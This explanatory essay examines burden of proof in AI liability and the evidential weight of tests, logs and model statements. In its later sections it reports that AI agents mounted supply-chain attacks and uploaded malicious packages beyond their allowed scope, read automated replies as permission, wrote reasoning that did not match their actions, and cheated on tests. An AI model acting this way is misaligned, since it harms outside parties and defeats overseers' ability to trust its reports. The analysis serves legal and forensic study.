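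The Directive would not help the company that sued Alibaba over an uploaded file in the earlier example. Only natural persons can claim for their damage, and the damage must be death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), harm to property that isn't purely professional, or the destruction or corruption of non-professional data. An upload copies a file without destroying or corrupting it. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also went on the market too early to be covered. But giving a model away does not by itself exempt the developer. The exemption for free and open-source software covers only software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and a company can supply something free of charge in the course of business. If a later Qwen model injured someone in Europe, the Directive might well apply to Alibaba.

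### What an expert could prove about an accident

How much claimants need this help depends on how hard it is to prove an AI defect without it. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines this difficulty through three invented accidents. For each one, it considers what a technical expert could prove, even if the defendant cooperated and handed over its documentation, training data and logs.

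A street-cleaning robot hits a baby stroller parked in front of a similarly coloured advertising banner, damaging the stroller and slightly injuring the baby. The robot's vision system may have mistaken the stroller for part of the banner. A recent software update may have made the robot ignore obstacles detected with low confidence, or vandals may have put stickers on the banner to disrupt its object detection. With the logs, an expert might find that the stroller was missing from the list of detected objects and that nobody had jammed the sensors. The expert could then link the missed detection to the decision to drive on, but this correlation would leave open other explanations, such as the stroller rolling into the robot's path because its brake was off.

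The second accident involves a delivery drone that hits a child who runs towards it as it lands. If the drone keeps a readable list of moving obstacles, the expert can check whether the child was on it. If a single neural network turns raw sensor data directly into rotor commands, there may be no such list, and the expert may not be able to tell a detection failure from a control failure. The manufacturer could also show that the same drone aborts its landing safely in an almost identical scene with slightly different weather. Cohere's failed attempt to repeat the upload could help Alibaba in the same way, though in both cases a rare fault might not recur in a rerun.

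The third use case concerns a classroom robot that adapts to autistic pupils. In one version, the robot fails to perceive a child with darker skin and hits the child. In another, a pupil without autism becomes dependent on the robot over months of play. The harm in the second version can't be traced to any single moment in the logs. An expert would have to show how the robot's adaptation changed its behaviour, how that behaviour changed the child, and that neither classmates nor staff caused the harm.

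Fernández Llorca and colleagues blame most of this difficulty on systems that learn correlations instead of causes, can't explain their outputs in human terms and respond unpredictably to small changes. They conclude that the law should lighten the victim's burden, but leave open how. They argue convincingly that access to records can be insufficient. Their study is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because many real claims will be simpler than the scenarios they chose, in which claimants had no insurance to fall back on and had to examine an AI system's internals.

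### The stroller claim, with and without the presumptions

Suppose the cleaning robot went on sale in the EU in 2027 and the baby's parents sue its manufacturer for the injury. They have a medical report and testimony from a passer-by who heard the collision, but nobody saw what happened in the seconds before it.

Under the ordinary rule, the parents first need the logs, and they might not get them. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) notes that German civil procedure, for instance, has otherwise recognised only specific disclosure obligations. Suppose they do get the logs and persuade the judge that the update left the robot defective. The manufacturer replies that the street slopes and the stroller had no brake on, so it may have rolled into the robot too late for the robot to stop, even without the defect. The robot's footage is too poor for the judge to decide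 what caused the collision, and the parents lose because they had to prove it.

Under Article 10, the court presumes the causal link, because the judge has found a defect and a collision injury is typical of a robot that misses obstacles. If the manufacturer must prove that the stroller rolled to rebut this presumption, the poor footage now hurts the manufacturer and the parents win. If it only has to produce some evidence that the stroller may have rolled, the slope might be enough, and the parents would again have to prove causation themselves. The first reading seems closer to the purpose of the Directive, since the second would give very little help to a claimant who has no evidence of her own about the cause.

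If the manufacturer had instead ignored the disclosure order, the court would presume that the robot was defective and, as a result, would probably also presume that the defect caused the damage. The manufacturer could still rebut both presumptions with evidence. If the robot was defective, the manufacturer would owe the same amount even if vandals' stickers had contributed to the accident, because Article 13 does not allow a reduction for a third party's contribution.

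The case is harder if the robot runs on a single opaque network and the expert studies it for months without finding a fault. The parents would argue that proof is excessively difficult but that a defect is still likely. Suppose the judge puts the probability of a defect at 65%. In Ireland, where the civil standard is the balance of probabilities, that is enough without any presumption. A German judge normally has to be convinced, which most people would take to mean well above 65%, so the presumption could change the result in Germany. This assumes that "likely" means more likely than not, since the Directive doesn't define the word.

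Courts had already eased the claimant's burden somewhat under the 1985 product liability directive. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the court held that a pacemaker could count as defective if its product group failed significantly more often than normal, even without proof that the particular device was faulty. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), it allowed national courts to infer a vaccine's defect and its causal role from serious, specific and consistent evidence, despite the lack of scientific consensus. The parents might therefore have won under the old law, but they would have depended more on a sympathetic judge.

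*Boston Scientific* might be especially useful against AI developers, because copies of a model share the same weights, so a fault found in one copy is likely to be in all of them. The claimant would still need to know how often comparable models fail.

The presumptions will also produce some wrong results. If the stroller did roll, the manufacturer pays for an accident it did not cause. It can protect itself next time by fitting a better camera and keeping the footage. These measures are useful to everyone, but they cost a small firm proportionately more than a large one.

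### Which national laws apply the Directive

An EU directive mostly takes effect through national laws, and countries had to have their laws for this one in force by 9 December 2026. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had adopted one by June. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), written about two months before the deadline, added Croatia to the countries that had adopted a law. It counted 12 more that had started the process and 13, including France and Spain, where no significant progress had been reported. Germany published its law on 27 October. In early December, Matheson reported that Ireland had still not published a draft, although the responsible department had indicated it would meet the deadline. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the proposed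 start date for Sweden's law, more than three weeks after the deadline.

A country's delay in passing a law to implement a directive can hurt claimants, since an injured person generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company. Without a new law, much would depend on how far judges could interpret the old one to fit the directive.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 directive continued to cover products placed on the market before that date, so neither would have covered a robot launched on 9 December itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the wording to "after 8 December". Jones Day adds that a substantial modification or update after the starting date may bring an older product under the new rules, which could matter for models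 that receive frequent updates.

National laws may be stricter or more lenient than the Directive only where it allows this. Even so, Eversheds Sutherland report that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the test for technical difficulty. They treat this as a permitted choice, but Article 10 doesn't offer one. A manufacturer in either country could therefore argue that the claimant must still show excessive difficulty.

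Germany has done the most to work out how disclosure would operate in practice. *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) summarises a parliamentary hearing in April 2026 at which industry wanted stronger protection for trade secrets and the national consumer federation wanted a right to information before any lawsuit. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor, saw little practical need for a right before lawsuits. He thought the prospect of court-ordered disclosure would encourage defendants to show their evidence early, if only to deter hopeless claims.

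The final German law also lets courts order outsiders such as suppliers and software providers to disclose evidence, although Wagner had doubted that a national legislature had the power to do this. A cloud company holding a robot's logs could therefore have to produce them. If it refuses, it may face penalties, but the court does not presume a defect, because that presumption applies only when the defendant fails to disclose. A&O Shearman describes a new procedure in which an expert can examine source code or training data before the claimant sees it, with only the parties' lawyers having access at first. This would make it harder for an AI developer to justify refusing all disclosure on grounds of secrecy.

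### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

On 28 September 2022, the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims in which the victim must show that somebody was at fault. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* describes the proposal's two main tools as a rebuttable "presumption of causality" and court-ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems.

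Under Article 4 of the proposal, the claimant would have had to show that the developer breached a duty of care intended to prevent the damage, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, and that the output led to the damage. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the output. Suppose a developer neglected a legal duty to test its agent for unauthorised uploads, and the agent later sent a customer's files to a stranger. The customer would not have had to use the model's weights to prove that the missing test led to the upload. The developer could have rebutted the presumption by showing that the test would not have caught the behaviour.

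This proposal was less generous to victims than the Product Liability Directive in one respect: they still had to establish fault. But it could have covered many losses that product liability leaves out, including a company's financial losses from a data leak. Now that the proposal has been withdrawn, a company suing over an upload to Beijing has no EU-wide presumption to help it.

Sources date the withdrawal differently because it took most of 2025. The Commission announced the planned withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February. According to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), the withdrawal notice appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October, following a Commission meeting on 16 July. Some accounts give July because a spokesperson confirmed the withdrawal at the end of that month, as Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission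 confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*.

The Commission said it was withdrawing the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it left open whether it would present a new one. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen also argued that the law would have led to fragmented rules. Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* lends this some support, describing the proposal as a minimum standard that left many decisive questions to national law. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the February announcement followed US Vice President JD Vance's criticism of EU regulation at a summit in Paris, but adds that the proposal's prospects had already been poor. American pressure may have contributed, but the official reason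 is believable without it. In May 2025 one of the Parliament's committees called the law premature and unnecessary.

### California's approach

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a company's AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the company can't escape liability merely by pointing out that no employee told the agent to.

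This statute does not create a presumption. The plaintiff still has to prove whatever the underlying claim requires, and the defendant can still dispute causation, blame someone else or argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The last argument is likely to cause trouble, because "the agent did something no one could have predicted" is close to the defence the statute forbids. A court would probably have to distinguish evidence about what the developer could have known from the bare claim that the agent acted by itself.

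SB 813, another California measure, raised the possibility of a presumption in the developer's favour. As introduced in 2025, it would have allowed independent bodies to certify AI systems, and certification would have helped a developer defend an injury claim. Certified developers have this protection only if the final statute expressly grants it. Otherwise, certification is ordinarily just one piece of evidence that the developer took care. A presumption of care would require an injured user to show that the developer was careless despite the certificate, using records that mostly belong to the developer and the certifier.

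### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Horizon prosecutions in Britain show what can happen when a legal presumption favours the party with the records. Horizon was an accounting system, made by Fujitsu, that the Post Office installed in its branches from 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often accused the subpostmaster who ran the branch of taking the money. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

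Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, after the Law Commission, the official body that advises on law reform, called it unnecessary. Courts then applied the common-law presumption that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

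In principle, the accused only had to produce some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution then had to prove that the system was reliable. But subpostmasters saw only their own terminals, while the Post Office and Fujitsu had the error logs and knew about bugs. An accused person could insist that the figures were wrong and still have nothing that a court would count as evidence of a fault. In 2019, in a civil case brought by subpostmasters, the High Court found that bugs could and did cause shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act that overturned hundreds more.

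Horizon also shows that moving only the burden of production can decide a case when the party that must produce evidence has no records. The burden is light for a party that has them, as a developer does for its own training data.

Either side in an AI dispute could benefit from a similar presumption. A developer's logs might appear to show that a customer told an agent to attack someone, and the customer would have no independent copy to check them against. An accuser's test software might record a model's actions wrongly, and the developer could not inspect the software.

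The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the criminal rule in January 2025, but that doesn't itself change the presumption. A separate proposed reform concerns compensation and would not change the criminal rule that failed the subpostmasters. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 on extending strict product liability to software and AI. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the final report should follow late that year. Eversheds Sutherland note that the review also covers the burden of proof in product claims.

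### Showing safety before release

A developer may also have to show that its system is safe before anyone alleges misbehaviour. This is usually done with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to produce them. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a similar commitment. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter agree to report, before releasing a model, why they consider its most serious risks acceptable.

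When a regulator can block a release, the developer bears the burden before the model is in use, and the question is what the model will probably do. The regulator can refuse if the developer's argument is unconvincing, so uncertainty counts against the developer. Kaplow's exception for decisions about future conduct supports this arrangement. Once a model is in use and someone alleges that it leaked a particular file, the question is whether it did, and uncertainty normally counts against the accuser.

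A safety case can also be sound when an accusation against the same agent is true. Suppose a developer correctly shows that its agent makes at most one unauthorised upload per million turns. If the agent runs 10 million turns a week, it could still make ten such uploads weekly, and a user whose file was in one of them would be right to complain. Conversely, the lack of a safety case does not prove that a developer's agent leaked anything.

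The Product Liability Directive connects the two stages by having the court presume a defect when a developer breaks a mandatory requirement meant to prevent the damage that followed. Breaking a promise in a voluntary code would not trigger this presumption by itself. Matheson points out that approval and compliance are relevant but don't rule out a defect, and adds that a recall doesn't by itself create a presumption of one. The rule on recalls seems wise, because a manufacturer that feared such a presumption might hesitate to recall a dangerous product.

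### Can a developer prove a negative?

The main objection to moving the burden is that developers would have to prove a negative. That is impossible for a claim about every possible prompt, but many narrower negatives can be proved. The manufacturer of the cleaning robot could disprove causation with clear footage of the stroller rolling, and Alibaba might be able to show from its cloud records that the Beijing bucket did not exist on 23 October.

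Whether a product is defective is a more general question, and a developer can often use tests to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If a model completes n independent test runs with no upload attempts, the upper end of the 95% confidence range for the true rate is about 3/n, by a common rule of thumb. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 clean runs. Alibaba can afford that many, but a three-person company may not be able to. The results also help only if the tests resemble real use, and a court may decide that for some harms even one in 100,000 is too often.

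One defence in the Directive does require proof of a very difficult negative. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer would struggle to prove this if an outsider found the problem with ordinary prompts a week after release. Countries may abolish the defence, subject to conditions. Still, the defence applies only after the claimant has established a defect, with or without a presumption, and the defendant must prove it, as with any affirmative defence.

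Supporters of the presumptions reply that the manufacturer controls the evidence. This is largely true of the cleaning robot, and it justifies an order to hand over the logs. It is only half true of a downloaded model, because the user has the record of the run. Article 9 allows for this by letting a defendant demand evidence from the claimant if it shows a need for that evidence. But no matching presumption applies against a claimant who refuses, so the developer would have to rely on the national court's other powers.

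Control of the evidence also can't fully explain the presumption for excessive difficulty, because the presumption applies even when the defendant has disclosed everything. A developer can therefore lose a case that neither side can explain. The better argument for the presumption is that somebody has to bear the cost of an unexplained injury, and a company that chose to sell an opaque product can insure itself and spread the cost over all its customers, which an injured child usually can't do. That is a good reason to make the company pay compensation, but not to fine it or call it dishonest, because such penalties depend on what the company knew or intended, and the difficulty of explaining its product is not evidence of either.

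## What test results, logs and a model's own statements can prove

An adjudicator that wants to fine a developer or call it dishonest needs evidence of what a particular model did and why. Accusers usually have some test results, logs and text the model wrote about its own actions. How much these prove depends on details that accusers often leave out.

### What an accuser has to disclose

A claim about a model's behaviour is testable if somebody else can recreate the conditions and look for the same result. To make this possible, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that incident reports give the exact version of the model and of the system around it, the tools the agent could use, and settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Investigators may also need a log of all inputs to and outputs from the model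 and its scaffolding, the code that connects a model to its tools, because faults in the scaffolding can look like faults in the model. For instance, a coding agent may fail to fix a bug because the scaffolding didn't show it every error message.

An accuser whose evidence comes from tests should also disclose how many runs it did, including the uneventful ones, and how it chose the examples it published. Readers can't tell from a trace alone whether it turned up once in ten runs or once in ten million. If the model is open-weight, the accuser can identify its copy with a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. For a closed model, it has only the version name that the developer's server reported.

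The exact prompt matters because a single line can greatly change the result. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave it simulated hacking exercises. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that named a few private subnetworks as in scope. Earlier attempts had all failed, and someone appeared to have left an internet connection on by accident. Other language models simulated the response to every command, so Astra could not harm anything real.

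In some runs Astra wrote malicious code, opened an account under a false identity and tried to get an unrelated open-source project to accept the code. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target installs. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most out-of-scope behaviour in early testing, Astra tried to deliver the malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. When AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the prompt, this fell to 4 of 49. If an accuser published the first result without the prompt, OpenAI would have no way to discover how much the result depended on that sentence being absent.

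AISI disclosed most of what a critic would want. It published five randomly chosen starting points, with their instructions and tools, and said it ran each scenario five times with a limit of 200 turns. But researchers picked the extracts from Astra's reasoning by hand, so they show that Astra sometimes wrote such things but not how often. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the test without OpenAI's help, because AISI could read the model's full reasoning and had the cyber classifiers (filters meant to block hacking) switched off.

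Some of this material may be too sensitive to publish, such as a customer's files or a working exploit. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted log in the incident report and keeping the complete one for investigators. That seems fair to both sides if the accused developer, or an expert it trusts, can also see the complete log.

### What each level of access can establish

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that what an investigator can conclude depends first on what they can access. In their invented example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be tampered training data, a corrupted document in the store the assistant consults, hidden instructions in its input, a model update or a weak check on transactions.

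| Access | Investigator in the example | Evidence within reach | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside ("black-box") | A regulator | Transcripts, timing and the reported model version | The assistant steered clients systematically, but the cause is unclear (low confidence) |
| Partial ("grey-box") | The financial firm | Prompts, logs, tool calls and stored documents | The stored document alone doesn't reproduce the steering, and the transaction checks ran as configured (medium confidence) |
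| Full ("white-box") | The model's developer | Weights, training data and training settings | The steering is linked to tampered training examples (high confidence) |

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, meant that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could establish from public information that the filters had let the instructions through, but not whether the model had mistaken them for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed logs, the model's reasoning and a record of changes to its defences.

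Full access doesn't guarantee an answer either. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate, and that their results can suggest a cause but don't automatically prove it. Nobody has yet evaluated the procedure they propose across real investigations. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, had everything in the bottom row of the table when it investigated four break-ins that its models had committed during hacking tests. It still could not find a single root cause for the faulty reasoning that worried it most.

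Many cases don't fit any single row of the table. In the Qwen dispute, Cohere and Alibaba each hold records that the other lacks, so an adjudicator could need evidence from both to reach a high-confidence conclusion.

A model's internal state during a run can vanish within a single request, and the exact text it was working from is usually lost too unless somebody logged it. Training data lasts much longer but stays with the developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the evidence that could best explain an incident is often the hardest to get for the people first affected. They propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties a behaviour to a specific version and configuration, because a developer can update a closed model before anyone investigates. Without such a record, a developer can say that its critics tested a different model, and neither side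 can prove whether that is true.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Suppose a model misbehaves in one run in 100,000 and the runs are independent. The probability that n runs all come out clean is

(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

If a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 100,000 runs, a developer that repeats the test 1,000 times has about a 99% chance of never seeing it, so the developer learns almost nothing from a clean result about whether the accuser is right. Even 100,000 runs would all be clean 37% of the time. That chance falls to 5% at about 300,000 runs, in line with the 3/n rule of thumb for 95% confidence. Cohere's one clean repeat of its prompt is therefore the expected result whether the behaviour is real and rare or will never happen again.

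The same 1,000 clean runs would be strong evidence against a claim of a higher rate. If the accuser had alleged one event in 100 runs, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 would be about 0.00004. A low alleged rate is much harder to refute than a high one, which is a good reason to ask the accuser for the raw counts. Test results can also count against the developer. Suppose it claims a rate of at most one in 100,000, and a critic sees two events in 1,000 runs. If the developer's claim were true, the chance of seeing at least two events would be at most about one in 20,000. This calculation doesn't apply if the critic searched through many prompts to find a bad one.

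Both sides need to count events in the same unit. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* gives Cohere's rate per action, and an agent may take dozens of actions in a run. At 50 actions per run, one event in 100,000 actions is about one in 2,000 runs, and about 6,000 clean runs would be enough to exclude that rate.

Test results are often not independent either. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI documented 19 actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests in July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Researchers traced all 19 to "a few connected behaviors", so any estimate of a rate should count them as a few events. The Astra test has a milder form of this problem, because AISI ran every scenario five times.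 With 100 scenarios, the margin of error on a rate of about 30% would be four percentage points either way if all 500 runs were independent, but nine if the five runs of each scenario always ended alike.

### Why one model has many rates

An average across many tasks can be badly wrong for any one of them. If users run 10,000 tasks equally often, and a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs of one task and never in the others, its overall rate of misbehaviour is one in 100,000. Somebody who knows which task to run has a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour within 29 runs, but testing only the other tasks would never reveal it. The 300,000 clean runs would refute the accuser only if they included the task at issue in about the right proportion.

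Average rates of misbehaviour can differ widely between tests, as two measurements of GPT-6 Astra show. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But in AISI's hacking exercises, Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Both results could be right, since Astra may behave better in everyday coding and worse when a hard exercise leaves it no legitimate way to succeed.

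The 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use. AISI generated its scenarios with guidance on what tends to provoke this behaviour, and OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked much of that behaviour. Astra sometimes wrote that its surroundings were simulated and gave this as a reason to attack, which may have raised the rate. But some runs used up their budget before Astra could finish an attack, which lowered the rate.

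Results that show no misbehaviour have the same limitation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. This is good evidence about those assignments but much weaker evidence about others. Anthropic's pre-release tests likewise gave no indication of how badly Mythos 5 would behave, partly because they never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and with some signs that it was real and others that it was simulated.

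Steering is another reason for rates to differ. Cohere's completions, which began with a half-written command, bear only on the second factor in

P(upload) = P(the model starts the command) × P(it completes the upload once started).

AISI's test also involved some steering, because most runs began with a prewritten summary of failed attempts, like those an agent writes when its working memory fills up. The summary did not suggest a supply-chain attack, and Astra also misbehaved in a separate set of scenarios without summaries. But AISI had selected those scenarios for high rates of misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rates aren't comparable.

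Steering is more useful for investigating causes. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript from points shortly before harmful actions and inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next step, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When three more turns separated them, it stopped in 40%, and without a reminder it never stopped. The difference is decent evidence that the model's own recent activity could outweigh an instruction, but these percentages don't estimate how often Mythos 5 attacks people. Anthropic also cautions that a replay may continue harmful behaviour already present in the earlier transcript.

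### Does a tendency prove a particular act?

Suppose an unknown AI agent sends a malicious contribution to an open-source project one night. The maintainer learns that only two companies were running hacking exercises with an open connection at the time, one using Astra and the other GPT-5.6 Sol. If they ran equally many exercises and AISI's rates applied to both, the probability that the company using Astra was responsible would be

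29.2 / (29.2 + 6.3) ≈ 0.82.

This is far above the civil standard of "more likely than not", but none of the evidence is about this particular contribution. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about whether a court should find against anyone on such evidence.

L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. Nobody issued tickets, and the organisers sue one spectator with no evidence except these numbers. The probability that he didn't pay is 0.501. If that were enough to win the case, the organisers could win against all 1,000 people in turn, including the 499 who paid.

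In the Blue Bus case, loosely based on a Massachusetts judgment of 1945, a bus forces a driver off the road at night, and the only evidence of who owned it is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in town. Most people think the company should not be liable. They would be much more willing to hold it liable if a witness said she saw a blue bus, even if tests showed that she identified colours correctly only 80% of the time.

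Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, proposed in 1986 that the difference is causal. If the witness is right, she says "blue" because the bus was blue. The company's share of the traffic has no such connection with the accident, and a court that relied on it would be right only by luck. One objection is that courts accept DNA evidence, which depends heavily on statistics about how rare a genetic profile is. Thomson can partly answer this, because the culprit did cause the sample to be at the scene. It is harder to explain why a court should prefer a weak causal clue to a strong statistical one if it would make more mistakes by doing so.

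David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher gave a different explanation in 2012, based on whether the evidence is sensitive to the truth. Evidence is sensitive if the court would probably not have reached its finding had the finding been false. If the bus had been red, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have run 80% of the buses. They think courts should care about sensitivity because of incentives, not for its own sake. A spectator who knows that the organisers will sue on attendance figures gains nothing by paying, because the figures will be almost the same whether or not they pay.

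Requiring sensitivity also creates problems. Suppose a thief is guilty, but a rival would have planted equally convincing evidence if the thief had been innocent. The finding against him is then insensitive, but most people would not want to acquit him for that reason. The argument from incentives also applies less well to companies than to spectators. If Blue Bus had to pay for every unexplained bus accident, it would still save money by driving more carefully, and only its smaller competitor would lose its reason to take care.

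On Thomson's account, AISI's rate is better evidence than the share of buses. The weights that produced the simulated attacks would also have helped to cause a real one, so the rate is somewhat like evidence of a motive. But it only gives a reason to expect an attack under certain conditions. On the sensitivity account, the rate does not identify the culprit, because AISI would have measured 29.2% whichever company's agent had sent the contribution. A log from either company would be much stronger evidence, since its contents would normally depend on what the agent did that night.

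The same distinction applies to AISI's own incident in July. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, so someone who knew only that one of the actions had affected them could estimate the probability that Mythos 5 was responsible at about 89%. AISI ran the tests, so it could presumably look up which model took each action instead of relying on that estimate.

Common-law courts generally refuse evidence of a person's bad character if its only purpose is to show that the person acted in character. That rule is less compelling for a model, because every exact copy has the same weights, and a copy tested in August will still have them in October. But a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, which limits this argument. Adding one sentence to Astra's instructions reduced its rate in the ten worst scenarios from 52% to 8%, and the maintainer in the example does not know what instructions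 either company gave.

The incentive argument works differently here because OpenAI can change how often Astra attacks, whereas a spectator can't change how many other people paid. Liability based on test rates would give OpenAI a reason to reduce attacks, though perhaps only in the tests. It would not encourage the company that left its connection open to take more care.

These problems don't arise when a claim is about the tendency itself. AISI's result directly supports a warning that Astra, without its filters, may attack outsiders during difficult hacking exercises. It might also help to show that a product is defective, as the failure rate of a group of pacemakers did in *Boston Scientific*. But before holding someone responsible for a particular attack, an adjudicator should want at least one piece of evidence that would probably have been different if another agent had carried out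 the attack.

### A model's reasoning, apologies and confessions

A trace often includes text in which the model appears to explain its behaviour. If the trace is genuine, it proves that the model wrote the text, but not that the text accurately describes what caused the behaviour.

Astra's reasoning in the AISI tests included false claims. In one run it wrote that a file's fingerprint was 63 characters long and therefore probably fake, but the fingerprint had the normal 64. Souly and colleagues think the model may have used the simulation to justify attacks that had another cause. In the ten worst scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs and always received the same automated reply, which told it to use its best judgement. It treated this reply as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after writing that the reply was probably automated.

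Innocent-looking reasoning is also poor evidence of innocence. The Decoder reports that the models AISI caught cheating on cyber tests rarely admitted it and didn't flag it in their reasoning. (AISI uses "cheating" without necessarily implying an intention to deceive.) In another AISI study, researchers gave models a history that already included reasoning about sabotage. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, AISI found that its reasoning didn't match its actions 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for two other Claude models, and AISI doesn't know why.

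In the best-documented case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, during a hacking exercise whose instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. In its first report, on 30 July 2026, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, which is what the models had repeatedly written. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

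Several experiments had changed Anthropic's view. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the responses to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic then edited the transcript just before the point where the model committed to the upload, to make the internet look more real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the upload stayed at around 45%. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks.

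Belief still made some difference. When the transcript explicitly stated that the target was a live machine on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Asking the model afterwards didn't settle the matter. Mythos 5 normally acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when promised that its operators would not read the reply. When it conceded that harm was possible and Anthropic asked why it was carrying on, it switched in 56% of cases to claiming that everything was certainly simulated. At least some of these contradictory answers must be wrong. Anthropic also found that asking "What's going on?" often produced a different answer from asking a pointed question about the internet. An accuser who publishes a single confession should therefore also publish the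 question and the other answers.

Anthropic now says that the model reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. This explanation is less flattering to the company than its old one, which makes the correction more believable. But much of the work relied on other language models to grade the results. METR has an agreement to investigate the incidents independently.

An apology is usually weaker evidence than a contradiction between words and actions. Suppose a model tends to agree with upset users, so it apologises in 90% of cases when it did what the user complains of and in 80% when it did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so an apology would raise the probability that an accusation is true from 30% to about 33%. These percentages are invented, but a tester could measure the real ones by making the same complaint about runs in which nothing went wrong. A confession is stronger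 evidence if it includes a checkable detail that the question did not supply, such as the name of a file the model moved.

People sometimes treat a model's answer as its developer's admission. In 2025 The Register asked Alibaba's Qwen chatbot whether Alibaba Cloud was a security risk to Western companies. The chatbot answered that the service was not inherently a threat but that Alibaba's ties to China created potential risks. Asianet Newsable's *Alibaba's AI Chatbot Seemingly Admits Its Cloud Poses Potential Risks* presented this as an admission. A model could assemble such an answer from published commentary, and nothing suggests that the chatbot had access to Alibaba's dealings with the government.

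A company's admission is good evidence because the speaker usually knows the facts and has something to lose by conceding them. Courts can attribute an employee's statement to an employer for similar reasons. A model has no information about its developer's internal decisions unless somebody put it into the training data or the prompt, and it will often write the opposite if the next user words the question differently. Alibaba does control some of Qwen's answers (a question about Tiananmen Square produced an error message), but that does not show that it endorses the rest.

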